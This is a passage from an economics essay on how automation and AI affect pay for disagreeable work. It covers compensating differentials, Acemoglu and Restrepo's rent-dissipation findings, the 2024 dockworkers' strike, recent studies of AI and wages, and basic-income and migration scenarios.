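With any of these elasticities, richer workers ask for more money to do dangerous work. But dangerous work becomes more expensive *relative to other work* only if the elasticity is above 1. Costa and Kahn's estimate may be too high for this purpose, because much besides income changed between 1940 and 1980, including the help available to unemployed people. The American studies that Viscusi and Masterman compared suggest that danger pay rises more slowly than wages as incomes grow. All these estimates concern the risk of death, and the elasticity for dirt, boredom or low status could be different.

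An elasticity of 1 would change the earlier examples. If machines cut disagreeable jobs to 10% of the total while everyone's income doubled, the premium would be $4,000 instead of $2,000. If AI took pleasant jobs and cut their pay by a fifth, distaste measured in dollars would also fall by a fifth, making the premium $9,600 instead of $12,000. Disagreeable work would then pay $49,600, less than a pleasant job paid before AI arrived.

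The premium depends on the income of people who might take the job. If AI doubled national income but all the gains went to shareholders who would never consider emptying bins, the marginal worker would be no richer and the premium would still be $6,000.

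## Bargaining power and the automation of well-paid jobs

An employer deciding whether to replace a worker with a machine needs to know how much the worker costs, but not the reason for that cost. Suppose two jobs each pay $56,000, and the workers in both could earn $50,000 in an ordinary, pleasant job. The first job is filthy, and the extra $6,000 is just enough to keep someone in it. The second is as pleasant as the ordinary job, so the extra $6,000 is a worker rent, perhaps won by a union.

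If a machine can do either job for $54,000, automating either one saves the employer $2,000. The worker in the filthy job moves to a pleasant one and loses $6,000 in pay, but avoiding the filth is worth $6,000 to them. The other worker also loses $6,000 but gets nothing in return. Counting the employer's saving, automation leaves people $2,000 better off in the first case and $4,000 worse off in the second. In both cases, the employer spends $54,000 to free someone who will produce $50,000 elsewhere. Relief from the filth more than covers that $4,000 difference in the first case, but the second case has no such benefit.

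A cheaper machine can make it worthwhile to automate the second job too, but the employer's saving still overstates the benefit. If the machine costs $46,000, the employer saves $10,000, of which $6,000 comes out of the worker's pay and $4,000 is a real gain.

In Rosen's model, rents come only from differences in taste, and they don't distort the employer's choice in the same way. If workers can move freely and one disagreeable job disappears, the marginal worker ends up leaving such work. That worker's whole premium was compensation for the disagreeableness and included no rent.

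### How rents attract machines

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, built a model of an economy in which some jobs pay rents. The wage in any job is

wage = base pay × rent factor

Base pay is what a group of similar workers earns in jobs that pay no rent. A rent factor of 1.5 means a job pays 50% more than base pay. The extra pay could come from bargaining, licensing rules or *efficiency wages* (high wages that employers pay to discourage slacking). The factor is fixed in the model, so workers can't save their jobs by accepting lower pay.

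Employers automate a job when a machine does the same work for less than the wage. Doing so is inefficient when

base pay × this job's rent factor > cost of the machine > base pay × average rent factor

The last term is what the worker would produce, on average, in the group's other jobs. If base pay is $40,000, the average factor is 1.1 and this job's factor is 1.5, any machine that costs between $44,000 and $60,000 is profitable for the employer but wasteful for the economy. Higher rents widen that range, so among jobs that are equally easy to automate, employers will automate the ones with high rents first.

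Acemoglu and Restrepo also extended the model to disagreeable work by multiplying the wage by a second factor for hardship. Hardship pay gives firms more reason to automate a job, just as rents do. But someone planning for everybody's benefit would count only the hardship, not the rents, as a reason to automate.

To test the model, they divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were immigrants. They estimated what share of each group's tasks machines took over between 1980 and 2016, assuming that only routine tasks were automated. Workers in the middle and lower middle of the pay distribution lost 15% to 20% of their tasks, while those with postgraduate degrees lost few.

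The first test compared better-paid and worse-paid people within each group. If the worst-paid earn no rents, automation can hurt them only by reducing demand for the whole group, while the better-paid can also lose their rents. For every 10 percentage points of its tasks that a group lost to automation, pay fell by about 16% in the lower part of the group and by 25% to 30% between its 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top, pay fell by about as much as at the bottom, possibly because machines couldn't do some of the best jobs.

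A second test examined which jobs workers left. Groups that lost more tasks to automation moved out of jobs that paid unusually well for similar workers, jobs whose holders took large pay cuts after being laid off, and jobs that people seldom quit. Together, the estimates suggest that the workers displaced by machines had been earning about 35% more than they could have earned elsewhere.

Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that these lost rents offset 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation. Simple arithmetic gives almost the same answer. Suppose displaced workers can earn $40,000 elsewhere, and a machine does their old job for 30% less, the saving the study assumes.

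| Rent in the old job | Old wage | Employer saves | Worker loses | Loss as a share of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $48,000 | $14,400 | $8,000 | 56% |
| 35% | $54,000 | $16,200 | $14,000 | 86% |
| 50% | $60,000 | $18,000 | $20,000 | 111% |

In the full model, cost savings from automation would have raised American productivity by 3% over the 36 years, but the net gain was only 0.3% to 1.3%. Average real wages rose by 0.5%, but would have risen by 4.5% without the loss of rents.

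The 30% saving is the weakest number here because it comes from industrial robots in manufacturing, and Acemoglu and Restrepo applied it to every industry for lack of a better estimate. If machines had saved 50%, the employer in the middle row would have saved $27,000, and the worker's $14,000 loss would have offset only about half of that.

### Telling rents from compensation

Acemoglu and Restrepo don't count hardship pay (compensating differentials) as rent, so they had to remove it from their data. They used a 1977 survey that asked Americans about their working conditions, whether their work was meaningful, and whether they would take a pay cut for better conditions. They turned the answers into a job-quality index for 49 industries, then subtracted the pay differences associated with it. In the test that compared people within groups, the estimated rent fell from 37% to 28%. Two of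 the other estimates barely changed.

This correction is probably too weak. An industry average gives a car plant's welders the same score as its bookkeepers. The correction is also a kind of hedonic wage study, so it can easily miss hardship pay, which then stays in the data.

Quit rates are a better test of whether high pay only makes up for bad conditions. If it does, the job is no more attractive than others, and people should leave it just as readily. But automation moved people out of jobs with low quit rates. A refuse collector who would need an extra $1,000 to put up with the work, and who gets an extra $6,000, also has a good reason to stay. So low quit rates show that workers valued these jobs, but not whether it was wasteful for employers to automate them.

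The evidence supports a premium for heavy physical work of at most about 12% of pay. If every automated job had carried a premium that large, the 35% would shrink to a rent of about 20% (1.35 divided by 1.12 is 1.21). In Acemoglu and Restrepo's calculations, a 20% rent still offsets 60% of the gains. The claim that automation destroyed large rents therefore holds even with a generous allowance for hardship, though the 90% figure may be too high.

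A rent of 20% to 35% also gives an employer more reason to buy a machine than a 12% hardship premium does. The study found that industries with higher rents automated more. This may partly explain why car plants, with their well-paid union jobs, had robots decades before restaurant kitchens did, although car bodies are also much easier for robots to handle than dirty plates.

Monopsony power can also lead employers to automate too much, as at the fish plant that would have to raise every cleaner's pay to hire one more. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that this has much the same effect as a rent, except that the workers don't receive the extra pay a rent would give them.

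### Danger pay when jobs are scarce

Employers can more easily avoid paying for hardship when workers have no other jobs to go to. *Labor Market Tightness, Wage Inequality and Workplace Amenities*, a study of Hungarian administrative records, measured this by comparing firms with high and low injury rates. Workers valued the safer firms at about 5% of pay. When unemployment fell by five percentage points, the extra pay at high-injury firms rose by 1.1% of pay, about a fifth of that value.

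For someone earning $40,000, the danger would be worth about $2,000 a year, and the pay for bearing it would rise by about $440 if unemployment fell from 9% to 4%. The dangerous firms also had persistently higher turnover, and workers moved to safer firms as jobs became easier to find. By the quit test, these firms were paying too little for the danger, especially when unemployment was high.

If AI caused widespread unemployment, danger pay would probably shrink just when more people needed dangerous jobs. But the Hungarian figures come from ordinary economic ups and downs, so they can't show how much danger pay would remain after a permanent fall in demand for labour.

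Low-paid workers also have trouble getting higher pay to make up for bad treatment by their managers. In *Power and Dignity in the Low-Wage Labor Market*, Dube, Naidu and Reich (2022) ran survey experiments with workers at Walmart, the largest employer in the United States. The workers would give up a meaningful amount of pay for dignity at work. Their answers about when they would quit also suggested that Walmart had monopsony power over them. Those in jobs with little dignity were more ready to quit over pay than other workers, but less ready to bargain.

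In 2014 Walmart set a company-wide minimum wage, which raised pay more in some states than in others. In Smith's competitive market, an employer forced to pay more than it needs to can let conditions get worse and still keep its workers. Dube and colleagues found no evidence that dignity or other amenities got worse. That fits an employer that had been holding down both pay and conditions, and it means that a higher wage floor need not make disagreeable jobs worse. But a higher wage floor doesn't protect workers from an employer who responds by replacing them with a machine.

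### The machine as a threat

A machine can lower pay even if no one buys it. Suppose a worker produces $80,000 a year and could earn $40,000 elsewhere. If the employer has no other way to get the work done, the two have $40,000 to bargain over. If they split it equally, the worker earns $60,000 and the employer keeps $20,000.

If a machine becomes available that can do the same work for $65,000, the employer still prefers the worker, who costs less. But the employer could now earn $15,000 without the worker, which leaves only $25,000 to bargain over. The worker's half is $12,500, so the wage falls to $52,500. Each $1,000 cut in the machine's price lowers the wage by another $500.

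A determined worker might call the threat to automate a bluff, because the employer would earn less with the machine than by paying the old wage. Some bargaining theories imply that such a threat should have no effect, so whether it has one is an empirical question.

Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, found that the threat of automation alone can lower pay. In American survey data, workers whose jobs were easier to automate earned less even where firms hadn't adopted the technology, and their pay rose less with each extra year of experience in an occupation. The effect was larger where unions were stronger, perhaps because workers there had more to lose, since their pay was further above what they could earn elsewhere.

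The economists Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu studied the same threat in a model of the whole economy. In their model, a firm that can't fill a job may automate it instead, which lets the firm negotiate a lower wage. The threat matters most in a boom, when firms have more reason to automate and workers would otherwise win large raises. Wages then rise less than productivity. Workers in disagreeable jobs depend on booms to improve their pay, so they have more to lose from this than people whose pay is good in any year.

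Arnoud's result seems to conflict with the faster pay growth that Cavounidis and colleagues found in threatened occupations, among the teamsters and in recent data. Timing may explain part of the conflict, because a machine that is years away discourages people from entering an occupation, while one that an employer could order tomorrow weakens the bargaining power of current workers. Nobody has yet shown which effect is usually larger.

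### From good jobs to bad ones

AI could also reduce rents without replacing the worker. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) starts from the problem that employers often can't see how carefully people work. One solution is to pay well for good results, so that workers have something to lose by being careless. In the paper's model, a good job combines the resulting rent with the discretion the worker needs to do it well.

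Suppose a careful worker always produces $100,000 a year, while one who does the minimum has an 80% chance of producing that amount and otherwise produces nothing. The worker would need $20,000 to make up for the effort of careful work and $10,000 for that of minimal work. The worker's outside option is worth $25,000.

The employer can pay only for success, and has to offer enough to make care worthwhile. Careless workers still get paid 80% of the time, so care raises their chance of being paid by only 20 percentage points. A fifth of the pay must therefore cover the extra $10,000 of effort, so the employer has to pay $50,000. After subtracting the cost of effort, the worker is left with $30,000, which includes a rent of $5,000. The employer could instead accept minimal work for a flat $35,000, but would make $45,000 on average instead of $50,000.

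AI then makes both kinds of work easier, but helps more with work that is just good enough. Careful work now takes $18,000 of effort and minimal work takes $6,000.

| | Good job before AI | Good job with AI | Bad job with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $50,000 | $60,000 | $31,000 |
| Worker's gain after effort | $30,000 | $42,000 | $25,000 |
| Employer's profit | $50,000 | $40,000 | $49,000 |

The gap in effort has grown from $10,000 to $12,000, so keeping the worker careful now costs $60,000. The employer switches to the bad job, which needs little judgement and pays $31,000. The worker ends up $5,000 worse off and the employer $1,000 worse off than before AI, even though AI made the work easier.

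An employer who foresaw this would ban AI, but bans are hard to enforce. Fahn and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40% of firms had bought official subscriptions to language models, while employees at over 90% of the firms surveyed used their own AI tools for work. Each worker gains from using AI while pay stays the same, and the employer changes the job later.

Better outside options can prevent the switch. If the worker in the example could get more than $34,000 elsewhere instead of $25,000, the employer would have to pay so much for minimal work that the good job would remain the better choice. A strong job market, generous unemployment benefits or a basic income could improve workers' outside options. When Fahn and colleagues modelled the whole labour market, the damage tended to reinforce itself, because firms created fewer vacancies when good jobs became less profitable, and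 this worsened everyone's outside option.

The argument depends on AI helping careless work more than careful work. In studies of writing and customer support, AI helped weaker workers most, which fits this assumption, but the tools studied may not resemble newer AI agents. AI might also make effort easier to monitor. In the example, an employer who could see effort directly would pay $43,000 for careful work and make $57,000. The worker would still lose the rent but would have to keep working hard. Fahn and colleagues offer a theory of what firms might do, but they haven't shown that firms are doing it.

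### American pay since ChatGPT

By mid-2026, American pay was weak enough for people to suspect that AI was holding it down. 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026) reports that real wages and salaries fell by 0.4% in the year to June. Labour's share of output in nonfarm businesses fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. These figures can't separate the effects of AI from those of inflation, earlier automation or the end of the unusually strong post-pandemic job market.

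In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the asset manager Apollo, tried to separate them by comparing occupations. They measured AI use with Anthropic's records of what people do with Claude. After 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in occupations with high AI use than in others. They found no clear effect on employment, and concluded that firms were taking the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting jobs.

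Only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, according to 凤凰网, which is too few to support firm conclusions. The employment estimate is also imprecise, consistent with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth. Exposed service occupations lost about a quarter of their employment relative to other service occupations, which does not suggest that firms were sparing jobs. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, pointed out that part of the pay gap could come from AI raising other people's wages.

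*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) provides better evidence. It compares occupations within the same industry or firm, in office-based industries such as finance and professional services. In official data, wages in occupations highly exposed to AI (the 90th percentile of exposure) fell by 4.9% relative to barely exposed ones (the 10th) by 2025. The gap had been 6.7% in 2024, so it wasn't growing steadily. Employment didn't clearly change. In a separate database built from online job adverts and professional profiles, advertised pay fell by 8.7% and starting pay by 10.8% by 2026.

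Workers in exposed occupations also became less likely to move straight to another job. The rate of such moves fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level, and workers' decisions to leave became less sensitive to their employer's pay. Both changes suggest worse outside options for workers and more monopsony power for employers. Junior workers had the largest pay losses, about 7.5%, while senior workers had no detectable losses.

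A standard formula links the second change to pay. On average in these data, 1% higher pay made people about 2.3% less likely to leave. Under the formula, a worker who earns $50,000 produces output worth about $61,000. If 1% higher pay made people only 2% less likely to leave, the same worker would earn about $48,800. Azar and colleagues treat such calculations as illustrations, since bargaining and working conditions also affect pay.

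Something other than AI may have affected the same occupations at the same time. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* describes research in which job adverts for exposed work began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, as interest rates rose. Azar and colleagues answer part of this objection. Wages in their exposed occupations weren't falling behind before 2022, and their results hold when they compare jobs within one firm in one year and account for remote work. But a firm that had hired too many programmers during the pandemic could still have held down their pay for reasons unrelated to AI.

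*AI Boom Yet to Alter Labor Force or Wages, Says Report* (Mallett, 2026), however, describes a report that found no noticeable effect of AI on American jobs or wages since 2019. Acemoglu told reporters in September that there was no convincing evidence of a significant effect on the pay of any industry or group, though he thought AI was more likely to lower pay in the United States than to reduce the number of jobs. On balance, AI has probably begun to hold down pay in exposed office jobs by a few per cent relative to other work, particularly for new recruits, but there is no good evidence that it has lowered average pay across the country.

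These jobs are mostly pleasant, so any rise in the premium for disagreeable work would come without a raise for the people who do it. Some office workers are evidently unhappy about AI, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, connects their resistance to Slok's finding about pay.

### The dockworkers' contract

The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth mainly to policies that weakened workers, and very little of it to technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute about half of the growth in pay inequality between groups since 1980 to automation, which suggests that the paper underrates its effect. But a group of workers with enough bargaining power can change how automation affects their pay.

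In October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. The union had broken off talks in June over a system at the port of Mobile, Alabama, that let trucks through the gates without union members. The strike lasted three days. Employers agreed to raise the top basic wage by 61.5% over six years, from $39 an hour to $63. If prices rise by 4% a year until the last raise in 2029, $63 will be worth about $52 in 2024 money, a real increase of about a third.

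The two sides reached a deal on automation in January 2025, after Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly supported the union. The contract keeps an existing ban on fully automated equipment. Employers can introduce machines that still need people, but only with agreed staffing and protection for existing jobs. Union members approved the contract with almost 99% of the vote, and it runs until September 2030.

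The raise and the limits on automation depend on each other. Many more machines are worth buying when labour costs $63 an hour than when it costs $39, so a raise without limits would have encouraged employers to replace the workers who won it. American farmhands had no such limits to protect them when the Bracero programme ended.

Dock work is dangerous, outdoors and often at night, so some of the pay compensates for those conditions. But much of the pay is probably rent. In the year to mid-2020, more than half of the dockworkers at the port of New York and New Jersey earned over $150,000, many of them by working very long hours. Queues for jobs also suggest rent, because if pay only made up for hardship, the marginal worker wouldn't care whether he got the job, and there would be no crowd of disappointed applicants. In 2004, hundreds of thousands of people entered a lottery for 3,000 casual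 jobs at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, where a different union represents the workers.

Where pay includes large rents, a limit on automation can prevent waste, because some machines save the employer money without saving the economy anything. Ports may have such machines. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. But a ban also blocks worthwhile machines, including some that would keep workers clear of moving containers. Importers and their customers pay for the delay in adopting them.

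Sharing the savings can avoid that problem. In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union accepted new machinery in return for a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed members' incomes. In the earlier example, the worker has a $14,000 rent and the employer would save $16,200 by automating. Both could gain if the employer paid the worker $15,000 a year to leave. Most workers can't get such an offer, because the employer can dismiss them and keep the $16,200.

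The dockworkers could insist on their demands because they control a bottleneck. JPMorgan analysts estimated that a strike could cost the American economy up to $5 billion a day, while the full $24-an-hour raise costs employers about $2.2 billion a year, at 2,000 hours per worker. Hotel cleaners also do hard physical work, but they have less bargaining power because guests can book elsewhere during a strike.

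## Who would do the remaining disagreeable work if AI could do most jobs

Dockworkers have bargaining power because shipping companies can't easily do without them. If AI did most desk work, cleaners and carers might gain the same kind of power, or former office workers might compete for their jobs and leave them with less than they have now. No economy has been through this, so the predictions below rest mostly on assumptions rather than evidence.

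### The most a person could earn

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what people would earn if machines could do every kind of useful work, given enough computing power. In the model, a worker can't earn more for long than it would cost to have a machine do the same work:

highest wage = computing needed to replace the worker × value of that computing in other uses

For physical work, Restrepo counts the energy machines use as well as the computing, and assumes that they can control any hardware they need. Suppose the computing and energy needed to do a hospital cleaner's work for a year could earn $30,000 elsewhere. A hospital that paid its cleaners $35,000 would save money by switching to machines, so their pay couldn't stay above $30,000. But it needn't fall to zero, because a hospital that used machines would have to pay what those resources could earn elsewhere. For the same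 reason, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) concludes that people can keep jobs even if AI is more productive at every task. A robot that works twice as fast as a person but costs three times as much is more expensive for the same work.

In Restrepo's model, total wages also end up at least as high as they were before AI. If they fell, some workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less confident. They point out that the comparison is with an economy that has no automation at all, while today's economy is already partly automated. The zone would also need land and raw materials, which AI companies might want too. Even if total wages rose, cleaners' wages could fall.

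### Four cases

The cost of a machine limits how much employers will pay. The least they can pay depends on what people would live on if they turned the job down.

Suppose people will take a cleaning job only if it at least doubles their income. Someone who gets $12,000 a year from relatives or charity would clean for another $12,000. Someone who gets $40,000 from shares or a *basic income*, an unconditional regular payment to everyone, would want another $40,000. The second person would keep the basic income while working, but would ask for higher pay because each extra dollar matters less to them.

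Now suppose a robot that does one cleaner's work costs either $100,000 a year or $20,000.

| Cost of a robot | Other income | Who does the work | Yearly pay | Who has the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $12,000 | People who need the money | $12,000 to $100,000 | Employers, unless workers are scarce or organised |
| $100,000 | $40,000 | People who mind the work least | $40,000 to $100,000 | Workers |
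| $20,000 | $12,000 | Robots, and people who work for less | $12,000 to $20,000 | Employers and robot owners |
| $20,000 | $40,000 | Robots | No human job | Whoever controls the robots and the payments |

Even if robots are too expensive to do a disagreeable job, the job may not pay well. If 100 people need work and there are only 60 jobs, employers can offer little more than $12,000. If there are 120 jobs, employers have to outbid one another, and pay can rise until customers refuse to pay more. Automating desk work could raise pay by making some customers richer, or lower it by sending office workers looking for other jobs.

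In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, AI does almost half of today's desk work by 2030. The paper estimates that wages outside desk work would end up 34% higher than without AI, while desk wages would be 11.5% lower and almost 18% of desk workers would be unemployed. Manual workers gain in this scenario because the economy grows quickly and desk workers have trouble changing occupation.

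But Korinek and colleagues left out advances in robotics. Every non-desk worker in their model also earns the same wage, so it can't show whether a cleaner would gain as much as an electrician. The average wage across all workers also depends on how easily the economy can add machines and data centres. In the main version of the extreme scenario, it is 10% higher than without AI, but it is 9% lower if that capital is hard to expand.

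Disagreeable work pays best when robots are expensive and people don't need the job. A care home would then have to offer at least $40,000 on top of the $40,000 its workers already receive. This case is closest to Smith's theory because pay depends on how much people dislike the work, not how badly they need money. If families or the government couldn't afford the care home, relatives would have to provide the care unpaid, or nobody would.

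If robots are cheap and cleaners have no other income, they can keep their jobs only by accepting less than $20,000. If the robot's cost fell to $10,000, less than anyone would accept, employers would stop hiring cleaners, and people would lose both the disagreeable work and the income from it.

With cheap robots and a good income that didn't depend on their jobs, people could do only the work they liked. But they couldn't protect that income by threatening to strike. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power. Owners with that much power could cut that income.

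### How long the bargaining power would last

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls tasks that machines can't yet do "weak links" because they hold back the rest of the economy. People who do these tasks can charge a lot, but only until a machine can do them more cheaply.

Suppose carers earn $35,000, and a shortage raises their pay to $60,000. A robot that could replace a carer costs $150,000 a year at first, and that cost falls by 10% a year. After about nine years, the robot costs less than $60,000, and carers have to accept lower pay to keep their jobs. About five years after that, their pay is back to $35,000. The raise therefore made the robot worth buying about five years earlier than if pay had stayed at $35,000.

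Restrepo expects pay to fall suddenly if the obstacle to automation is a lack of know-how, and gradually if it is a shortage of computing power. In care work, pay would probably fall gradually even after someone designed a good robot, because factories would need years to build millions of them. Carers would have time to bargain for benefits that would continue after they were no longer scarce, such as a pension fund or a share in the robots, much as West Coast dockworkers did in 1960.

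### Models in which people keep more

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of national income eventually falls to zero, because computing power keeps growing and the number of workers doesn't. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes one assumption by making physical work far harder to automate than desk work. In Bara's example, machines take over desk work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. Between those two points, workers receive half of all income.

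The 80-year gap depends on the assumption that computing power grows by 22% a year. If it doubled every year, machines would take over physical work after about 27 years. Labour keeps a permanent share only if computing power stops growing or some essential physical task can't be automated, and there is no strong reason to think bathing a patient is such a task. Bara's example makes a long period of human physical work plausible but doesn't show how long it would last.

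In *What will be scarce?*, Imas gives a different reason why people might keep working. As people get richer, they spend more on things they value partly because a person provides them, such as teaching, nursing and hospitality. In one of Imas's experiments, people bid 44% more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy, but only 21% more for an AI-generated one.

Many patients might prefer a nurse for conversation but a machine for embarrassing tasks like emptying bedpans, and a preference for human-made art doesn't show otherwise. If they do, demand for human contact would keep people in the more pleasant parts of care work and leave the disagreeable parts to robots, much as Wilde hoped. Restrepo doubts that patients would still prefer a person if a machine gave much better treatment.

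*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit on growth will be the cost of having people check what AI does. That would keep people employed, but not necessarily in better jobs. Content moderators, for example, already check the cases that software can't settle, and the work makes some of them ill.

In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks left for people, but they collapse if there is a hardest task and machines master it. Nobody knows which of these is true, so none of these models is a forecast of carers' pay.

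### What labour's falling share shows

American workers' share of income in nonfarm businesses fell to a record low of 52.8% in mid-2026. Restrepo's model predicts a decline, but the share was already falling well before ChatGPT.

Pay can rise even when workers' share of income falls. If automation raises an economy's output from $100 to $120 and cuts workers' share from 60% to 54%, their total pay rises from $60 to $64.80. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They expect further automation to raise wages in all twelve countries they studied. But in the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI always raises output per worker but raises wages only if AI and workers complement each other.

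In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of total income falls from 60% to 45%, while output ends up 32% higher than without AI. Workers in total therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital get the whole gain. The recent American figures are less encouraging than Autor and Kausik's history because inflation-adjusted pay fell slightly in the year to June 2026, though one bad year could have many causes.

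How far labor's share of income falls may depend on whether new kinds of work appear. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), it settles at about 40% if none do and about 60% if new tasks fully offset automation. The share counts a surgeon's salary and a cleaner's wages together, so it can't show how pay for disagreeable work has changed. It also doesn't show who owns the capital. Cleaners who owned a good part of it would be in the second or fourth row of the table and could turn down a bad job, but most own very little.

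### Machines, shorter hours or taking turns

Long before AI, writers suggested ways to get unpleasant work done without relying on poverty to make people do it. Wilde wanted to give it to machines. He thought sweeping a slushy street for eight hours in an east wind was disgusting work that nobody could do with dignity. He also saw the danger described in the third row of the table, and proposed that everyone own the machines.

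Common ownership would change who gets the income, but it wouldn't make the machines cheaper to run. If robots cost more than three times as much as employing a person to wash dishes, a publicly owned restaurant could justify buying them only if it valued sparing that person the work at more than twice the cost of employing them. Wilde's argument works better where the costs are close, because a public owner could take into account workers' dislike of the job, which a private employer ignores when workers have no choice.

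Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) describes a future United States where the government makes every trade equally attractive by adjusting working hours. If too few people volunteer for mining, the government shortens the miners' day until enough do. If nobody would do a job even for ten minutes a day, it stays undone. The government can also declare a job "extra hazardous" and rely on young men's desire for honour to attract volunteers.

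Bellamy's system works like Rosen's market, except that it compensates people for disagreeable work with shorter hours instead of higher pay. Everyone gets the same income, so nobody takes a bad job because they are poor. But if miners work four hours instead of eight, the country needs to train and employ twice as many of them. That would be expensive in a busy economy and much cheaper in one where AI had left many people without work.

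Bellamy's utopia doesn't rely entirely on volunteers, though. Every recruit must spend the first three years as a common labourer, doing whatever work superiors assign, so young people do much of the worst work without having chosen it. The government can also draft workers if too few come forward.

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that making everyone do a full share of every dirty job would require far too much state control. He favoured partial, symbolic sharing, to break the link between doing dirty work and being looked down on. He also admired a San Francisco refuse company owned by its collectors.

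In a review for The New York Review of Books, Ronald Dworkin called Walzer's wider theory of equality unattainable and incoherent. Walzer wanted societies to settle questions of justice by their own shared understandings. But if a society's shared understanding is that the lowest caste should collect the rubbish, the collectors have few grounds to object under Walzer's approach.

A more practical objection is that sharing disagreeable work wastes skill, since a surgeon who spends a day sweeping streets isn't operating. AI would weaken this objection, because if software did most of a lawyer's work, the economy would lose little when the lawyer spent a day sweeping. But washing a frail person safely takes practice, so short compulsory stints would suit street cleaning better than care.

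### Paying people enough to refuse

The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argues for a basic income partly because it would let people refuse bad jobs. Employers would then have to improve those jobs, pay more or do without. Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2018), in *Basic income and the freedom to lead a good life*, contrast this kind of approach with the usual twentieth-century answer to poverty, relying on growth to create jobs. *Exit strategy or exit trap* (2022) describes the benefit as a "power to say no".

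A basic income that doesn't cover rent gives people little power to refuse work. In *Dignity and Deprivation*, Dore notes that the payment Van Parijs proposed as politically feasible in the short term wouldn't provide a comfortable living by itself. Dore looks ahead to a society rich enough to pay out about 40% of national income, which in the United States today would be roughly $45,000 per adult.

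Trials suggest that modest payments have small effects on work. Eva Vivalt and colleagues compared 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. The larger payment led people to work one to two hours less a week, but did not clearly improve the quality of their jobs. In a German trial, just over 100 people received €1,200 a month for three years. They worked about as many hours as the comparison group, but were more likely to change jobs and more satisfied with their work.

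These trials can't fully test the theory. An employer who loses a recipient can hire somebody outside the trial without improving the job. And a worker who knows the money will stop after three years has good reason to keep a bad job.

An older Canadian experiment is a closer test. In the late 1970s, every household in the town of Dauphin, Manitoba, could claim a guaranteed income, which shrank as earnings rose. David Calnitsky later studied a survey of local firms and found signs that the firms had to pay more to attract workers. This supports Van Parijs, but the evidence comes from one small town and a temporary scheme.

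Even a generous basic income wouldn't protect pay once robots were cheap, though it would let people live without the job. *Jobs, basic income, and the future of the techno-market economy* (2017) describes another objection, from social democrats, who think a basic income could do more harm than good without better public services and stronger collective bargaining. For example, a carer with a basic income can quit, but may still need a union to get a hoist installed.

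### Migration instead of raises or robots

The four cases assume that employers can hire only local people. Suppose local workers want $40,000 for a care job and a robot costs $100,000, but someone who earns $8,000 abroad would come for $25,000. The care home can then hire the migrant instead of raising pay or buying the robot. The migrant gains a lot and care costs less, but local carers don't get the raise.

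According to an article in The New York Review of Books, American nursing homes would eventually have to raise pay or find no workers if the country were cut off from the world, but new immigrants kept coming. Excluding migrants doesn't guarantee a raise, though, as the end of the Bracero programme showed.

In the Gulf states, oil wealth pays for secure public jobs and benefits for citizens, and foreigners do almost all the disagreeable work. Foreigners make up about 95% of Qatar's workforce. Employers have had legal power to stop migrants from changing jobs, though Qatar has loosened these rules. A country that paid a basic income only to citizens could end up the same way, with citizens free to refuse disagreeable work and migrants doing it for low pay.

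Remotely controlled robots could let people do disagreeable jobs in another country without migrating. When shelf-stocking robots in Tokyo convenience stores get stuck, workers in Manila take control of them remotely. Workers doing disagreeable jobs this way would avoid the danger and the smell, but they would not get the host country's wages or a vote there.

More people might want these jobs if AI harmed poorer economies. Imas expects the shift towards human services to work best in rich countries, and worries about places that have relied on producing commodities for those countries.

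### Who would have a political voice

Language models affect well-paid office workers first, and these workers are better placed than cleaners to get help from governments. Americans with degrees vote more than those without. Lawyers, doctors and accountants have professional bodies, and most legislators are graduates. Many cleaners and carers work alone or at night, and some are migrants who can't vote.

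The policies office workers ask for would matter a great deal to cleaners. Rules that require a human lawyer or accountant to approve AI's work would protect office workers' jobs, so fewer of them would compete for cleaning jobs. A basic income would help cleaners directly. Payments only to people who had lost office jobs would not help cleaners, who might have to help fund them.

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, keeping desk workers' incomes where they would have been without AI would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. Even after this transfer, the rest of the economy would be more than 20% better off. Korinek and colleagues note that transfers on this scale after a technological change would be unprecedented.

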